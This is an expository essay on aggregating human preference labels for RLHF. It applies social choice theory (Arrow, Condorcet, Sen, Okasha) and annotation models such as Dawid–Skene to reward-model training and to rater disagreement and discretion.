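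The company can test this explanation by asking raters for their reasons or by giving them similar questions later. Raters who slipped at random will often change their answers, while those who misread a rule should keep making the same choice. Either test requires several labels from the same person. If different raters had judged each pair, the company would have seen that A beat B and C by 60 to 40 and that B beat C by 100 to 0, but not that the same 40 people had ranked A lower both times.

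### Can a shared standard produce the failures that Ge and colleagues found?

Ge and colleagues set aside the case in which raters make noisy estimates of one truth. Their proof that Bradley–Terry fitting can violate unanimity relies on two groups with opposed rankings. A company whose raters share a standard is safe from this violation only under certain conditions.

If the raters never make mistakes and the reward model can express the ordering in the company's specification, the model can fit every label by scoring the better answer higher, and its predictions become more confident as training continues. But suppose the reward model can only add or subtract points in proportion to an answer's length, while the specification prefers 100 words to either 50 or 200. Then no setting of the model can rank 100 words first, even if every rater does.

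Failures can also occur when the reward model can express the standard. In the example with three answers and their near-copies, the two groups of voters split 60 to 40 on every pair except c′ and c, where everyone preferred c′. Bradley–Terry fitting uses only these totals, and raters applying a single standard could have produced the same ones. Suppose the correct order is a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. Most of the comparisons need specialist knowledge, so raters get them right only 60% of the time. But c has an obvious spelling mistake that c′ lacks, so every rater prefers c′ to c. The totals are the same as before, so the fitted model again scores c above c′.

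Under the formula, a lopsided result implies a large difference in quality, but some small differences are obvious and some large ones are hard to see. The company's reward model therefore gets wrong the one comparison that its raters got right every time. This isn't unfair to any rater, since they all wanted the same thing. A more flexible reward model would avoid this failure.

Majority consistency can fail in the same way, even with a fully flexible reward model. If A is the best of three answers under the specification but is hard to judge, raters might choose it over B and over C only 60% of the time, while always recognizing that B is better than C. The fitted scores would then rank B first. Both failures are possible under the instrument view, but the company can judge how serious they are by how often the trained model departs from its specification.

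### Criteria in place of voters

Arrow's problem can return even with one perfectly accurate rater, because a specification usually has several criteria. Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest in the loft, and the chatbot writes three answers:

- A gives a complete plan, including protective clothing, but makes several false claims about wasp biology.
- B is accurate and gives a shorter plan, but leaves out every safety precaution.
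- C makes one small factual mistake and mostly tells the user to call a pest controller.

An expert scores each answer out of 10, with a higher harmlessness score for a safer answer:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 9 |

Suppose the guidelines tell raters to prefer whichever of two answers does better on at least two of three criteria: helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Answer A beats B on helpfulness and harmlessness, B beats C on helpfulness and truthfulness, and C beats A on truthfulness and harmlessness. Raters who follow the guidelines will then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is Condorcet's cycle with criteria in place of voters.

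Raters who all follow this rule correctly give the same labels, so they agree 100% of the time, but no set of scores can reproduce the cycle. A rater who compares only two answers at a time would never notice the problem, because the rule clearly decides every pair. High agreement shows that raters follow the guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines describe a coherent ranking.

Okasha (2011) makes this argument about science in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists judge theories by several criteria, such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, and that there is no unique method for weighing them. Two scientists could share the criteria, weight them differently and choose different theories without either being irrational. Okasha noticed that combining the rankings of theories on each criterion is formally the same problem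 as combining voters' rankings.

Arrow's conditions also look reasonable for criteria. If one theory is better than another on every criterion, it should be better overall. A method for combining the criteria should work however they rank the theories. How it ranks two theories shouldn't depend on how the criteria rank a third, and no single criterion should always prevail. Arrow's theorem then implies that no method based on rankings alone can meet all these conditions for three or more theories, so on this argument there are no acceptable methods, whereas Kuhn thought there were too many.

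The same reasoning applies to a specification's criteria, and it explains why some of the axioms matter. Anonymity still seems unnecessary, since a company may care more about harmlessness than helpfulness. Unanimity is harder to give up for criteria than for raters, because an answer that really is better on every criterion can't be worse by the specification, whereas five raters can all be wrong about which answer meets it.

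A company could accept a dictator among its criteria by putting harmlessness first and using the others only to break ties. Okasha considers a similar rule for science, in which fit with the data comes first. The objection is that data are noisy, so a tiny advantage in fit may mean nothing. Harmlessness ratings are noisy too, and under a strict priority rule the difference between a 6.1 and a 6.0 would outweigh any difference in helpfulness.

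OpenAI's instructions for the final InstructGPT evaluations avoided this by letting a much more helpful answer beat one that was only slightly more truthful or harmless. Raters who judge the size of a difference use more information than Arrow's theorem allows.

### Sen's escape

Amartya Sen showed that extra information of this kind can avoid Arrow's result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most social choice theorists have moved beyond purely negative readings of the theorem and are interested in what becomes possible when some of its assumptions are relaxed. Okasha applies Sen's approach to criteria.

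Replacing rankings with scores isn't enough, because the winner can depend on the arbitrary choice of scale, even when how well each answer meets each criterion stays the same. With every criterion scored out of ten, the rows of the table add up to 18 points for A, 17 for C and 16 for B. If the expert had scored truthfulness out of 20, doubling all the scores in that column, B would win with 25 points to C's 24 and A's 21. If harmlessness had been scored out of 20 instead, C would win with 26 to A's 24 and B's 17.

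The criteria also have to be comparable. For example, the company might decide that one point of truthfulness counts as much as two points of helpfulness. Once it has set these weights, a weighted sum gives a consistent ranking and satisfies the versions of Arrow's conditions that apply to scores. An answer that is better on every criterion gets a higher total, no single criterion always decides the ranking, and how two answers compare doesn't depend on a third.

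Okasha points out that a more limited comparison, between percentage changes, can also work. If every criterion has a genuine zero and no negative values, a 10% loss on one can be compared with a 15% gain on another. The company could then multiply the scores. A gets 162, C gets 63 and B gets 54, and changing the units of any column doesn't change that order. Okasha's example is Bayesian reasoning, which ranks theories by multiplying how plausible each one was beforehand by how well it predicts the evidence. It is less clear what zero helpfulness would be, or whether an answer with twice the score is twice as helpful.

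Sen's approach avoids Arrow's problem but brings back Kuhn's, because many different weights satisfy the conditions. On the instrument view, the company may choose the weights because the specification belongs to it, but it also has to tell the raters what they are. If the guidelines list helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness but not how to trade them off, one careful rater could weight them equally and choose A while another counts truthfulness double and chooses B. An observer might think the raters wanted different things from a chatbot, when they disagreed because the company had given them an incomplete standard.

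### Replies to Okasha

Some philosophers doubt that the necessary comparisons are available. Stegenga argues in his reply, also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, that Sen's strategy isn't compelling for scientific theories. Okasha agrees in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015) that Sen's strategy will work only in some cases, but rejects Stegenga's claim that two criteria must share a scale to be comparable. The percentage comparisons are a counterexample to that claim. Rizza disputes where Okasha locates the informational problem behind the theorem in *Arrow's theorem and theory choice* (2014).

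This objection seems less damaging for a company than for science. Scientists may hope to discover the right balance between simplicity and accuracy, but a company can decide how much helpfulness to give up for a safer answer, even if no independent fact makes that decision correct.

Another solution is to use grades. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes judging theories in the same qualitative terms on every criterion. In *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, Boyer Kassem (2026) considers grades that have an order but no fixed distance between them. Rating guidelines could similarly define a "serious" problem separately for truthfulness and harmlessness, so that a serious falsehood counts as much as a serious danger. Raters would probably find this easier than deciding whether an answer deserves a 6 or a 7.

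The philosopher Michael Morreau made a different objection, which Okasha partly accepts. Morreau argued that unrestricted domain is too strong a requirement, because some criteria can rank a given set of theories in only one way. If Copernicus's theory is simpler than Ptolemy's, it couldn't have been less simple and still been the same theory, so a rule doesn't need to cover that case.

Okasha concedes that unrestricted domain is too strong here, but replies that Arrow's other conditions can still conflict over a smaller range of cases. He cites a partial result by the economist John Weymark for two criteria, one of which has a fixed ranking. If neither criterion allows ties, some rule satisfies all the other conditions. But among any three theories, a single criterion alone decides the order of at least one pair.

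Morreau's point is less reassuring for a developer writing a specification. The three answers about wasps also have a fixed text, so some of their rankings may be fixed too, but raters apply the same guidelines to a very wide variety of answers. If the guidelines treat similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses alike, as most rules do, they are likely to rank some answers in a cycle.

### When the developer's own staff disagree

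So far we have assumed that the developer has one specification, even if its criteria conflict. Coyne notes that the extension model can treat the designers' preferences as "relatively homogeneous", but in OpenAI's summarization project the researchers initially agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

Suppose three employees at the company rank the wasp answers differently. The lawyer ranks them C, A, B, the product manager A, B, C, and the safety researcher B, C, A. They have no majority favorite, and this time the conflict is between people who may want different things. If the company always follows the safety researcher, that person is a dictator in Arrow's exact sense, because the company is combining three employees' rankings and one of them always prevails.

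A company may be happy with this arrangement, since employees don't normally have an equal vote on product policy. But it needs a way to settle disagreements among its staff before it checks its raters. Otherwise the lawyer and the product manager might write conflicting gold labels, and the company would mark raters wrong for agreeing with one of them instead of the other.

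## How should labels be combined if they measure one standard?

Once a company's staff agree on one standard, each comparison has a correct label, and the raters' job is to find it. A branch of social choice theory studies this kind of problem, in which people vote to settle a question of fact. Conitzer and colleagues mention it under the name "epistemic democracy". Theorists in this branch judge a voting rule by how often it produces the correct answer, so a company can use their results without treating its raters as an electorate.

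Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrast two views of voting. In the first, people have their own preferences, and voting is meant to find a good compromise. In the second, some candidates really are better than others, and each ballot is a noisy estimate of which ones are. Conitzer and Sandholm find the second view especially sensible for tasks such as selecting documents, which is similar to what raters do.

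### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known result on the second view is also Condorcet's. Suppose one of two options is correct, and each voter independently has the same chance of choosing it. If that chance is above 50%, the majority in a group of three or more voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

Take raters who are each right 75% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are right, which has a probability of 0.75³, or 42.2%, or if exactly two are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, also 42.2%. The total is 84%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

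| Number of raters | Each right 75% of the time | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 84% | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 90% | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 99.7% | 85% | 15% |

As the last column shows, adding raters makes the majority vote less accurate if a badly worded guideline leads most of them to the wrong answer. Even when most raters are right, using three instead of one triples the cost of a label and adds nine points of accuracy, so a company on a fixed budget might prefer to label three times as many pairs with one rater each.

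### Voting rules as estimates

With three or more answers, the company can look for the *maximum likelihood estimate*. For each possible ranking, it calculates how probable the raters' ballots would be if that ranking were correct, then picks the ranking that makes them most probable.

Condorcet assumed that a voter orders any two candidates correctly with a fixed probability above one half. The most likely ranking is then the one that agrees with the largest number of individual pairwise judgments. According to Conitzer and Sandholm, Condorcet solved the problem for two and three candidates, and two centuries later Young solved it for any number.

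Suppose three raters rank three answers A > B > C and two rank them B > C > A. Their rankings contain 15 pairwise judgments. A > B > C matches 11 of them, B > A > C matches 10, and B > C > A matches 9, so A > B > C is the most likely ranking.

A may still not be the answer most likely to be best. To check, the company has to add up the probabilities of all the rankings with A on top and do the same for B. If each pairwise judgment is right 75% of the time, and every ranking was equally likely beforehand, A has a 69% chance of being best and B has a 31% chance. If judgments are right only 55% of the time, B is more likely to be best, with a 44% chance to A's 40%. Each judgment is then such weak evidence that the total number of wins matters most, and B wins 7 of its 10 comparisons while A wins 6. Condorcet had argued that an alternative that beats every other is the most likely to be best.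 This example fits Young's (1988) correction in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that the Borda count sometimes gives a sharper estimate.

Conitzer and Sandholm asked, for each common voting rule, whether any pattern of rater errors would make it the best way to estimate the right answer. They found one for the Borda count. Suppose each extra Borda point a place earns doubles the probability that a rater puts the best answer there. With three answers, a rater then puts the best one first 57% of the time, second 29% and last 14%. On the five ballots, B has 7 points and A has 6, so B is twice as likely as A to be the best answer.

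If raters are measuring something, choosing a rule is therefore partly an empirical matter. The developer can use gold labels to find out what errors the raters make, such as how often they rank the best answer last, and choose the rule that suits those errors. A developer who treats raters as voters has no theorem for choosing between majority voting and the Borda count.

Some voting rules don't suit any pattern of errors, at least if raters err independently and with the same probabilities. If two batches of ballots each point to the same ranking, a good estimate from both together must give that ranking too. The *Copeland rule*, which ranks candidates by their head-to-head majority wins and losses, can fail this test. Without the assumption of independence, Conitzer and Sandholm show, one could invent a pattern of errors to justify any voting rule.

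### Finding the accurate raters without an answer key

These estimates treat all raters as equally good. A company can measure each rater's accuracy against gold labels, but producing them takes its own staff's time. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate accuracy without them. In their problem, several doctors had taken the same patient's history, the histories differed, and nobody knew the true answers.

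It may seem impossible to grade people without an answer key, but the pattern of agreement gives them away. Suppose one rater is right 95% of the time and two others 60%. If their errors are independent, the first rater agrees with each of the others on 59% of comparisons, while those two agree with each other on only 52%. For any two raters with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the agreement rate *a* satisfies

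$$2a - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

With three raters, there are three such equations, enough to find all three accuracies. For the first rater, (2*p*₁ − 1)² = 0.18 × 0.18 / 0.04 = 0.81, so *p*₁ is 95%.

Dawid and Skene's method handles any number of raters, and raters who each judged different items. It usually runs as follows:

1. Take the majority label on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional answers, and estimate how often that rater gives each label when each answer is the true one.
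3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. If π_t is how common the true answer *t* is overall, and C_j(t, y) is the probability that rater *j* gives the label *y* when the truth is *t*, then

$$P(t \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C_j(t, y_j)$$

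*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which accounting for each annotator's error rates overturns the majority. Category 1 makes up 20% of items and category 2 the rest. Two annotators put an item in category 1 and a third puts it in category 2. But the first two often mistake category 2 items for category 1 (40% and 30% of the time), while the third rarely mistakes a category 1 item for category 2 (10%). Multiplying each category's share of items by the probabilities of the three labels gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, or about 0.01, for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.077, for category 2. The item therefore has an 89% probability of belonging to category 2.

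The Dawid–Skene method also works when some people click at random, because labels unrelated to the truth cancel out of the formula. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) constructs a case in which most of the crowd are spammers. Majority voting fails there no matter how many labels are collected, but the Dawid–Skene estimate quickly converges on the right answers.

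It has weaknesses too. The repeated steps can settle on estimates that are better than any nearby ones but not the best overall, which is why *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) proposes a more careful starting estimate. Passonneau and Carpenter also note that if too many annotators are systematically wrong, the model can't separate "the truth from the lies".

That second weakness matters for preference labels. In the painkiller example, 60 raters thought the guidelines allowed specific doses and 40 thought they didn't. If many comparisons depended on this rule, the method would start from the larger group's reading and rate the other 40 as unreliable, even if they had read the rule correctly.

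Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the method to preference labels, with a tie as a third possible label. They assume that every comparison has a hidden true preference, though they say they don't mean to impose a single objectively correct answer. The method still gives a low reliability score to a rater with unusual tastes, as it does to a careless one, which is harmless only if the company wants one standard applied.

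### From agreement to accuracy

A company that has only an overall agreement rate can still make a rough estimate, by solving the earlier formula, *a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)², for the accuracy *p*:

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}\right)$$

The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's screened raters converts in this way to an accuracy of about 84%. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers converts to about 75% if the two groups were equally accurate.

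The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently and that accuracy is the same for every rater and every comparison. Differences between raters matter little in a large team, because the formula still gives roughly their average accuracy, but differences between comparisons matter a lot. Suppose every rater gets the same 45% of comparisons right and flips a coin on the rest. Two raters would then agree about 73% of the time, as OpenAI's raters did, but each would be right only about 73% of the time. A majority of 25 raters would be no better than one rater on the comparisons where they flip coins.

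The agreement rate can't distinguish these situations, but the way the labels split can. Here is what a company should expect from 1,000 comparisons with five raters each, in two cases that both have an agreement rate of 62.5%:

| Split | Every rater 75% accurate on every comparison | All correct on a quarter of comparisons, coin flips on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 238 | 297 |
| 4 to 1 | 410 | 234 |
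| 3 to 2 | 352 | 469 |

A shortage of 4-to-1 splits suggests that raters find some comparisons easy and have no idea how to judge others. The company can read the 3-to-2 cases and look for a rule that keeps coming up.

### Is a 60–40 split just noise?

With more raters, a single comparison can be informative. Suppose gold labels show that raters are right 75% of the time, and 100 of them split 60 to 40 on a new pair. If they were applying a shared standard with their usual accuracy, about 75 would have chosen the better answer. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 4.3, so 60 is about 3.5 standard deviations below that. A split this even would happen by chance in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons.

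This tests the simple form of the instrument view, because the labels can contradict its prediction. A failed test doesn't show that the raters are voters, though. Many of them may have misread the same guideline, the standard may not settle the case, or the pair may be harder than usual, so that each rater had only a 60% chance of getting it right.

If the pair was just hard to judge and the raters' errors were independent, a majority of 100 raters is still right about 97% of the time, so the company can use the label the 60 chose. If the raters split over what a guideline means, as in the painkiller example, the company has to decide the meaning itself.

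### Errors that everyone shares

A mistake about the guidelines that all the raters share is more worrying, because their labels can look excellent. Suppose the guidelines tell raters to prefer the shorter of two answers if both are complete, but everyone remembers only "prefer the shorter". In one comparison out of five, the shorter answer leaves out something essential. Raters also slip at random 5% of the time. Any two of them agree on 90.5% of comparisons, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 95%, but each is right only 77% of the time. Adding raters removes the random slips, but the majority's accuracy never rises above 80%, because the extra raters apply the same incomplete rule.

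Two people who make the same mistake count as agreeing, a problem Passonneau and Carpenter sum up as "two wrongs make a right". In one project they report, annotators marking the names in a text tended to overlook the same hard names, so they agreed in error more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent.

Low agreement doesn't prove that labels are bad. Passonneau and Carpenter took 45 words, including many on whose meanings trained annotators had agreed poorly, and had up to 25 crowdworkers label each use. In most cases, the Dawid–Skene model estimated with high certainty which meaning was right, and the labels cost less than half as much as conventional ones. But the model assumes that errors are independent, so a shared misunderstanding would inflate that certainty.

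Statistics computed only from the raters' labels cannot expose a misreading of the guidelines that all the raters share. Someone who knows what the guidelines were meant to say has to check a sample of the labels, including some from unanimous cases.

### One majority label or every label?

A company with five labels on each pair can train its reward model on all five or only on the majority label. Xiao and colleagues prove that training on the majority label gives the Condorcet winner, if there is one, the highest score (Condorcet consistency), assuming that every rater has ranked every answer and that the reward model is flexible. Under these assumptions, the fitted scores follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majorities they win. In the election with 60 and 40 raters, A wins two majorities, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first, whereas training on all the labels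 put B first.

Using the majority label for each pair also helps on the instrument view. In the earlier example, where A was the best answer but hard to recognize, fitting all the labels put B first. Fitting only the majority labels discards the size of each majority and puts A first, as long as there are enough raters for the majority to be right on every pair.

Conitzer and Sandholm showed that no pattern of independent, identically distributed errors makes the Copeland rule the best estimator. Because the rule ignores margins of victory, it loses information when those margins are meaningful, but it is also less easily distorted when the margins aren't meaningful.

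In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) analyze this trade-off. Their model fits the instrument view well because all the labelers apply the same underlying standard and differ at most in how reliably they follow it. If the company's formula for the labelers' errors is correct, using every label is clearly better. The variance of the fitted standard then falls roughly in proportion to the number of labels per item, but only in proportion to the square root of that number with majority labels. With 25 labels per item, using them all reduces the variance 25-fold, while using the majority label reduces it 5-fold, ignoring constants. If the formula is wrong, the advantage can reverse, because extra labels per item stop reducing the variance when all of them are used, while majority labels still reduce it at the slower rate.

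Majority labels also make the reward model overconfident. Suppose that on many similar pairs, each rater has a 73% chance of choosing the first answer. A majority of five chooses it 87% of the time, so a reward model trained on majority labels learns a score difference of about 1.9, instead of the 1 it would learn from individual labels. In reinforcement learning, this has the same effect as almost halving β, the penalty on moving away from the starting model, so a company that switches to majority labels without changing β will move its model further from the starting model.

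Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on images, since few large datasets keep every label. One set had 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each labeled by 39 crowdworkers. Using all the labels gave more accurate and better calibrated predictions than using only the majority label. In a larger set, over 80% of the images had unanimous labels and the choice made little difference, but using all the labels again did better on the 441 images where at most 90% of people agreed. In a third test, with simulated labelers, the full set of labels did best, followed by Dawid–Skene probabilities, Dawid–Skene labels and majority labels. Chatbot answers are harder to judge than birds, and a formula for raters' errors is less likely to be right, so the robustness of majority labels may matter more in RLHF than it did in these tests.

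As a compromise, Huang and colleagues train on one estimated label per comparison but give it more weight if the reliable raters agreed, so a 3-to-2 vote counts less than a 5-to-0 vote. They report better results than standard methods on alignment benchmarks. The adjustment is fairly small, since their formula gives an evenly split comparison at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

A company has good reason to store the individual labels, whichever training method it uses. Cheng and colleagues prove that an analyst can't work out how confident the labelers were from majority labels alone, unless the analyst already knows how many labelers there were and how their errors behave. They recommend that datasets generally include the individual labels, because anyone can still take the majority later.

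## What happens when the guidelines leave the answer open?

No company can foresee everything a chatbot might write, so raters will meet comparisons that their guidelines don't settle. They have to choose anyway, and they may choose according to their own values, although the methods for combining labels assume that each comparison has a correct label for them to find. This is probably the best objection to the instrument view. If raters' values decide many of the labels, the company is training its model partly on what its raters want, even if it believes it is measuring something else.

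Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. Suppose the guidelines tell raters to prefer answers that are accurate, refer people to experts and don't make patients anxious. One answer tells the user to see a doctor now, because they may have depression, diabetes or even a brain tumor. Another tells them to see a doctor, who will surely make them feel better quickly. Both refer the user to an expert, but the first is more accurate and the second is more soothing, so a rater's choice will depend on whether they care more about accuracy or about avoiding anxiety.

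### Four reasons why raters disagree

Raters could disagree over these two answers for at least four reasons. One rater may have skimmed the second answer and missed that it mentions a doctor. Two raters may read the word "anxious" differently, if one thinks it covers any mention of a tumor and the other only exaggerated warnings. They may agree about which answer is more accurate and which is more soothing, but have no instruction about which quality matters more. Or the company may have told them to put accuracy first, and one of them ignores this because they believe a chatbot shouldn't frighten people.

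| Cause | How it shows up | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | The rater often answers differently when asked again | More labels, more time per item, checks on attention |
| Different readings of a word | Each rater is consistent, but raters explain the word differently | A definition and worked examples |
| Conflict between principles | Raters agree about which answer each principle favors, but choose differently | A priority or trade-off between the principles |
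| Disagreement of values | Raters understand the company's rule and think it is wrong | A decision about whose values should count, and an instruction to apply it |

A company can correct careless errors and misreadings without taking a position on anything controversial. Conflicts between principles are harder to resolve because deciding which principle takes priority is itself a value judgment, but raters who dislike the company's rule can still apply it. If people want different things for themselves, the company may not need a single rule and could let each user choose.

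In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), researchers read 100 disputed comparisons from each of two preference datasets and worked out why the raters had disagreed. Some disagreements were about how to organize an answer, and others were matters of personal taste. Raters also disagreed about whether a model should have refused a request and which of two refusals was better. A company could settle most questions about refusals by writing a clearer policy, but a policy on taste would be harder to justify.

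The causes of disagreement also affect each other. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement research, notes that people from different groups may interpret the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways. An analyst could easily mistake this for a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which might mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater could apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them the same question twice wouldn't reveal the problem. Xu and colleagues, who want developers to preserve disagreement, accept that separating it from error is still difficult in practice.

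Guidelines can leave open a question of fact rather than one of values. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better if the car will drive perfectly, and much worse if it won't. In the paper's human study, changing what people believed about the system's abilities changed their preferences. Two raters who both want a quick and safe journey could therefore disagree because nobody told them how well the car drives.

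### How often do principles conflict?

Buyl and colleagues use the term *alignment discretion* for the freedom that raters have to decide which answer is better. To measure it, they take a list of principles and ask which of two answers each principle favors, if either. There are three possible results:

- *Consensus.* At least one principle favors an answer, and none favors the other. "Be helpful" favors "911" over "You should call the emergency telephone number", and no principle favors the longer reply.
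- *Conflict.* Two principles favor different answers. "Be helpful" favors "Take an aspirin", but "refer to experts" favors "See a doctor".
- *Indifference.* No principle favors either answer.

On this account, raters need discretion only when principles conflict or none favors either answer. If a rater goes against a consensus among the principles, Buyl and colleagues count the choice as arbitrary. For conflicts, they count how often raters side with each principle. Suppose "avoid harm" and "be helpful" conflict in 100 comparisons, and raters side with "avoid harm" in 70. A Bradley–Terry model then scores "avoid harm" about 0.85 higher than "be helpful". Because the model compares principles instead of answers, its scores show how much weight raters gave each principle, even if nobody told them to weight any.

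The researchers applied this method to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another public dataset of safety judgments. They used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project for drafting a chatbot's rules with public input, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide which answer each principle favored. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of comparisons. Raters went against a consensus among the principles 28.9% of the time in the Anthropic data and 14.4% of the time in the PKU data. When the PKU raters judged helpfulness and safety separately, they went against a consensus 20.0% of the time on helpfulness and 14.0% on safety.

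Buyl and colleagues conclude that raters have too much discretion and often use it arbitrarily. The figures show that raters had a lot of discretion, but "arbitrary" is too strong, because nobody had given them these 21 principles. Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant. A rater who went against the consensus might have had a good reason that wasn't on the list, especially since a consensus can rest on one principle if the other 20 favor neither answer.

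GPT-4o may also have applied some principles badly. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that even deciding whether an answer meets a principle such as "reject cruelty" can take discretion. When they had GPT-4o choose the better answer itself, its choices contradicted the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that mostly shows that its choices were consistent with its own judgments.

When principles conflicted, raters in the Anthropic data sided most often with those against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. They sided least often with those favoring helpfulness, obedience and free speech, which is unsurprising in a task about harm. No principle won or lost all its conflicts, so the raters weren't following a strict ranking.

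Models may not learn these priorities in training. Reward models trained on the Anthropic data ordered between 14% and 28% of pairs of principles differently from the raters. Buyl and colleagues then used such reward models to train two language models, which ordered 44% and 71% of pairs differently from the raters, slightly more than before training. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 50%. But the researchers measured the language models' priorities by asking them to choose between two answers, and a model's choices may not match what it writes.

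### Are raters like judges?

Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, who also have to apply general principles to cases that nobody foresaw. They draw on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who distinguished rules from principles. A rule either applies or doesn't, but principles have weight, and a judge may have to decide which of two principles weighs more in a particular case. The former Israeli judge Aharon Barak argued that the rule of law is impossible without some discretion. By this comparison, a company should make sure that raters use discretion consistently and that someone can review the results, rather than try to abolish discretion.

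The researchers also describe differences between judges and raters. A judge makes a few high-stakes decisions, whereas raters make thousands of small choices whose combined effect is hard to see. Legal precedents develop gradually, which gives other courts time to correct them, but a company can reproduce a trained model's behavior in millions of conversations at once. Buyl and colleagues compare alignment today to a "kangaroo court" in which annotators have "unchecked power".

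Raters seem to resemble judges in the task they do but not in the power they have. Judges usually publish their reasons, losing parties can appeal, and later courts may have to follow the decision. A rater records only a label and may never learn how a colleague decided a similar case. The company can discard that label without giving a reason. OpenAI's chat room for edge cases came closer to a system of precedent, but the researchers set the precedents.

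Raters are more like officials who decide benefit claims under a department's rules. These officials have to use judgment when the rules are vague, and two of them may decide similar claims differently, but the department can reverse either decision and clarify the rule. Likewise, raters' values can influence a model without the raters having any right to that influence, so discretion alone doesn't make them voters.

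Even if the objection is right, a label can't show which response the specification favors when the specification, including its unwritten part, has no answer for that comparison. A company that trains on the label anyway can't accurately describe it as a reading of the specification.

### Does the rater have an opinion?

Raters' values can settle an open case only if raters have values that bear on it. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that raters always do. They looked for people who gave different ratings to the same or similar material in two datasets.

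The first, PRISM, has ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who wrote their own prompts and scored the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers deliberately sought prompts about values and controversial subjects (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). The second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), has ratings from 100 people, who scored the same 150 mostly borderline prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers gave "What's the weather today in Seattle?" as an example of 0 and a question about child trafficking as an example of 100. They told people to use their own values and judgment for everything in between.

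Ghafouri and colleagues counted two ratings by the same person as inconsistent if the prompts were similar and the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs of ratings were inconsistent, or 36%. The PRISM figures are less clear, because the main table gives 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 20%, but an appendix gives about 55% at the same similarity threshold, from a set of 43,933 pairs. Some of the differences in the 136 pairs were probably reasonable, since only 65 of those pairs were ratings of the same answer.

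The best evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which the same person rated a model's identical answer to the same prompt more than once. Their scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as *non-attitudes*, in which the rater probably had no opinion to report, and 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For example, someone gave 87 and later 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

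Of the other five cases, four appeared to be lapses of attention and one was a genuine but unsettled opinion. The researchers selected all 44 because the scores differed, so the cases can't show how common non-attitudes are. Some cases could also have a simpler explanation. PRISM participants saw several answers at once, so an ordinary greeting might have looked worse next to a friendlier one.

In PluriHarms, the same person sometimes gave very different scores to differently worded prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. Across three pairs of these prompts, 16.7% of paired scores differed by more than 30 points. In one pair, both prompts asked, in different technical terms, how to make a nuclear reactor more reactive while defeating its safety systems, and one person scored the first 100 and the second 0. However, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some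 of those decisions are debatable. In another pair, both prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app, but only one specified "without exploiting them", which could reasonably lower its score.

### What happened to the 18.6%?

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the combined result. For this they used a different measure, because few PluriHarms prompts were near-duplicates. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variance they would expect from random groups of the same person's scores:

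$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in random groups of the person's scores}}$$

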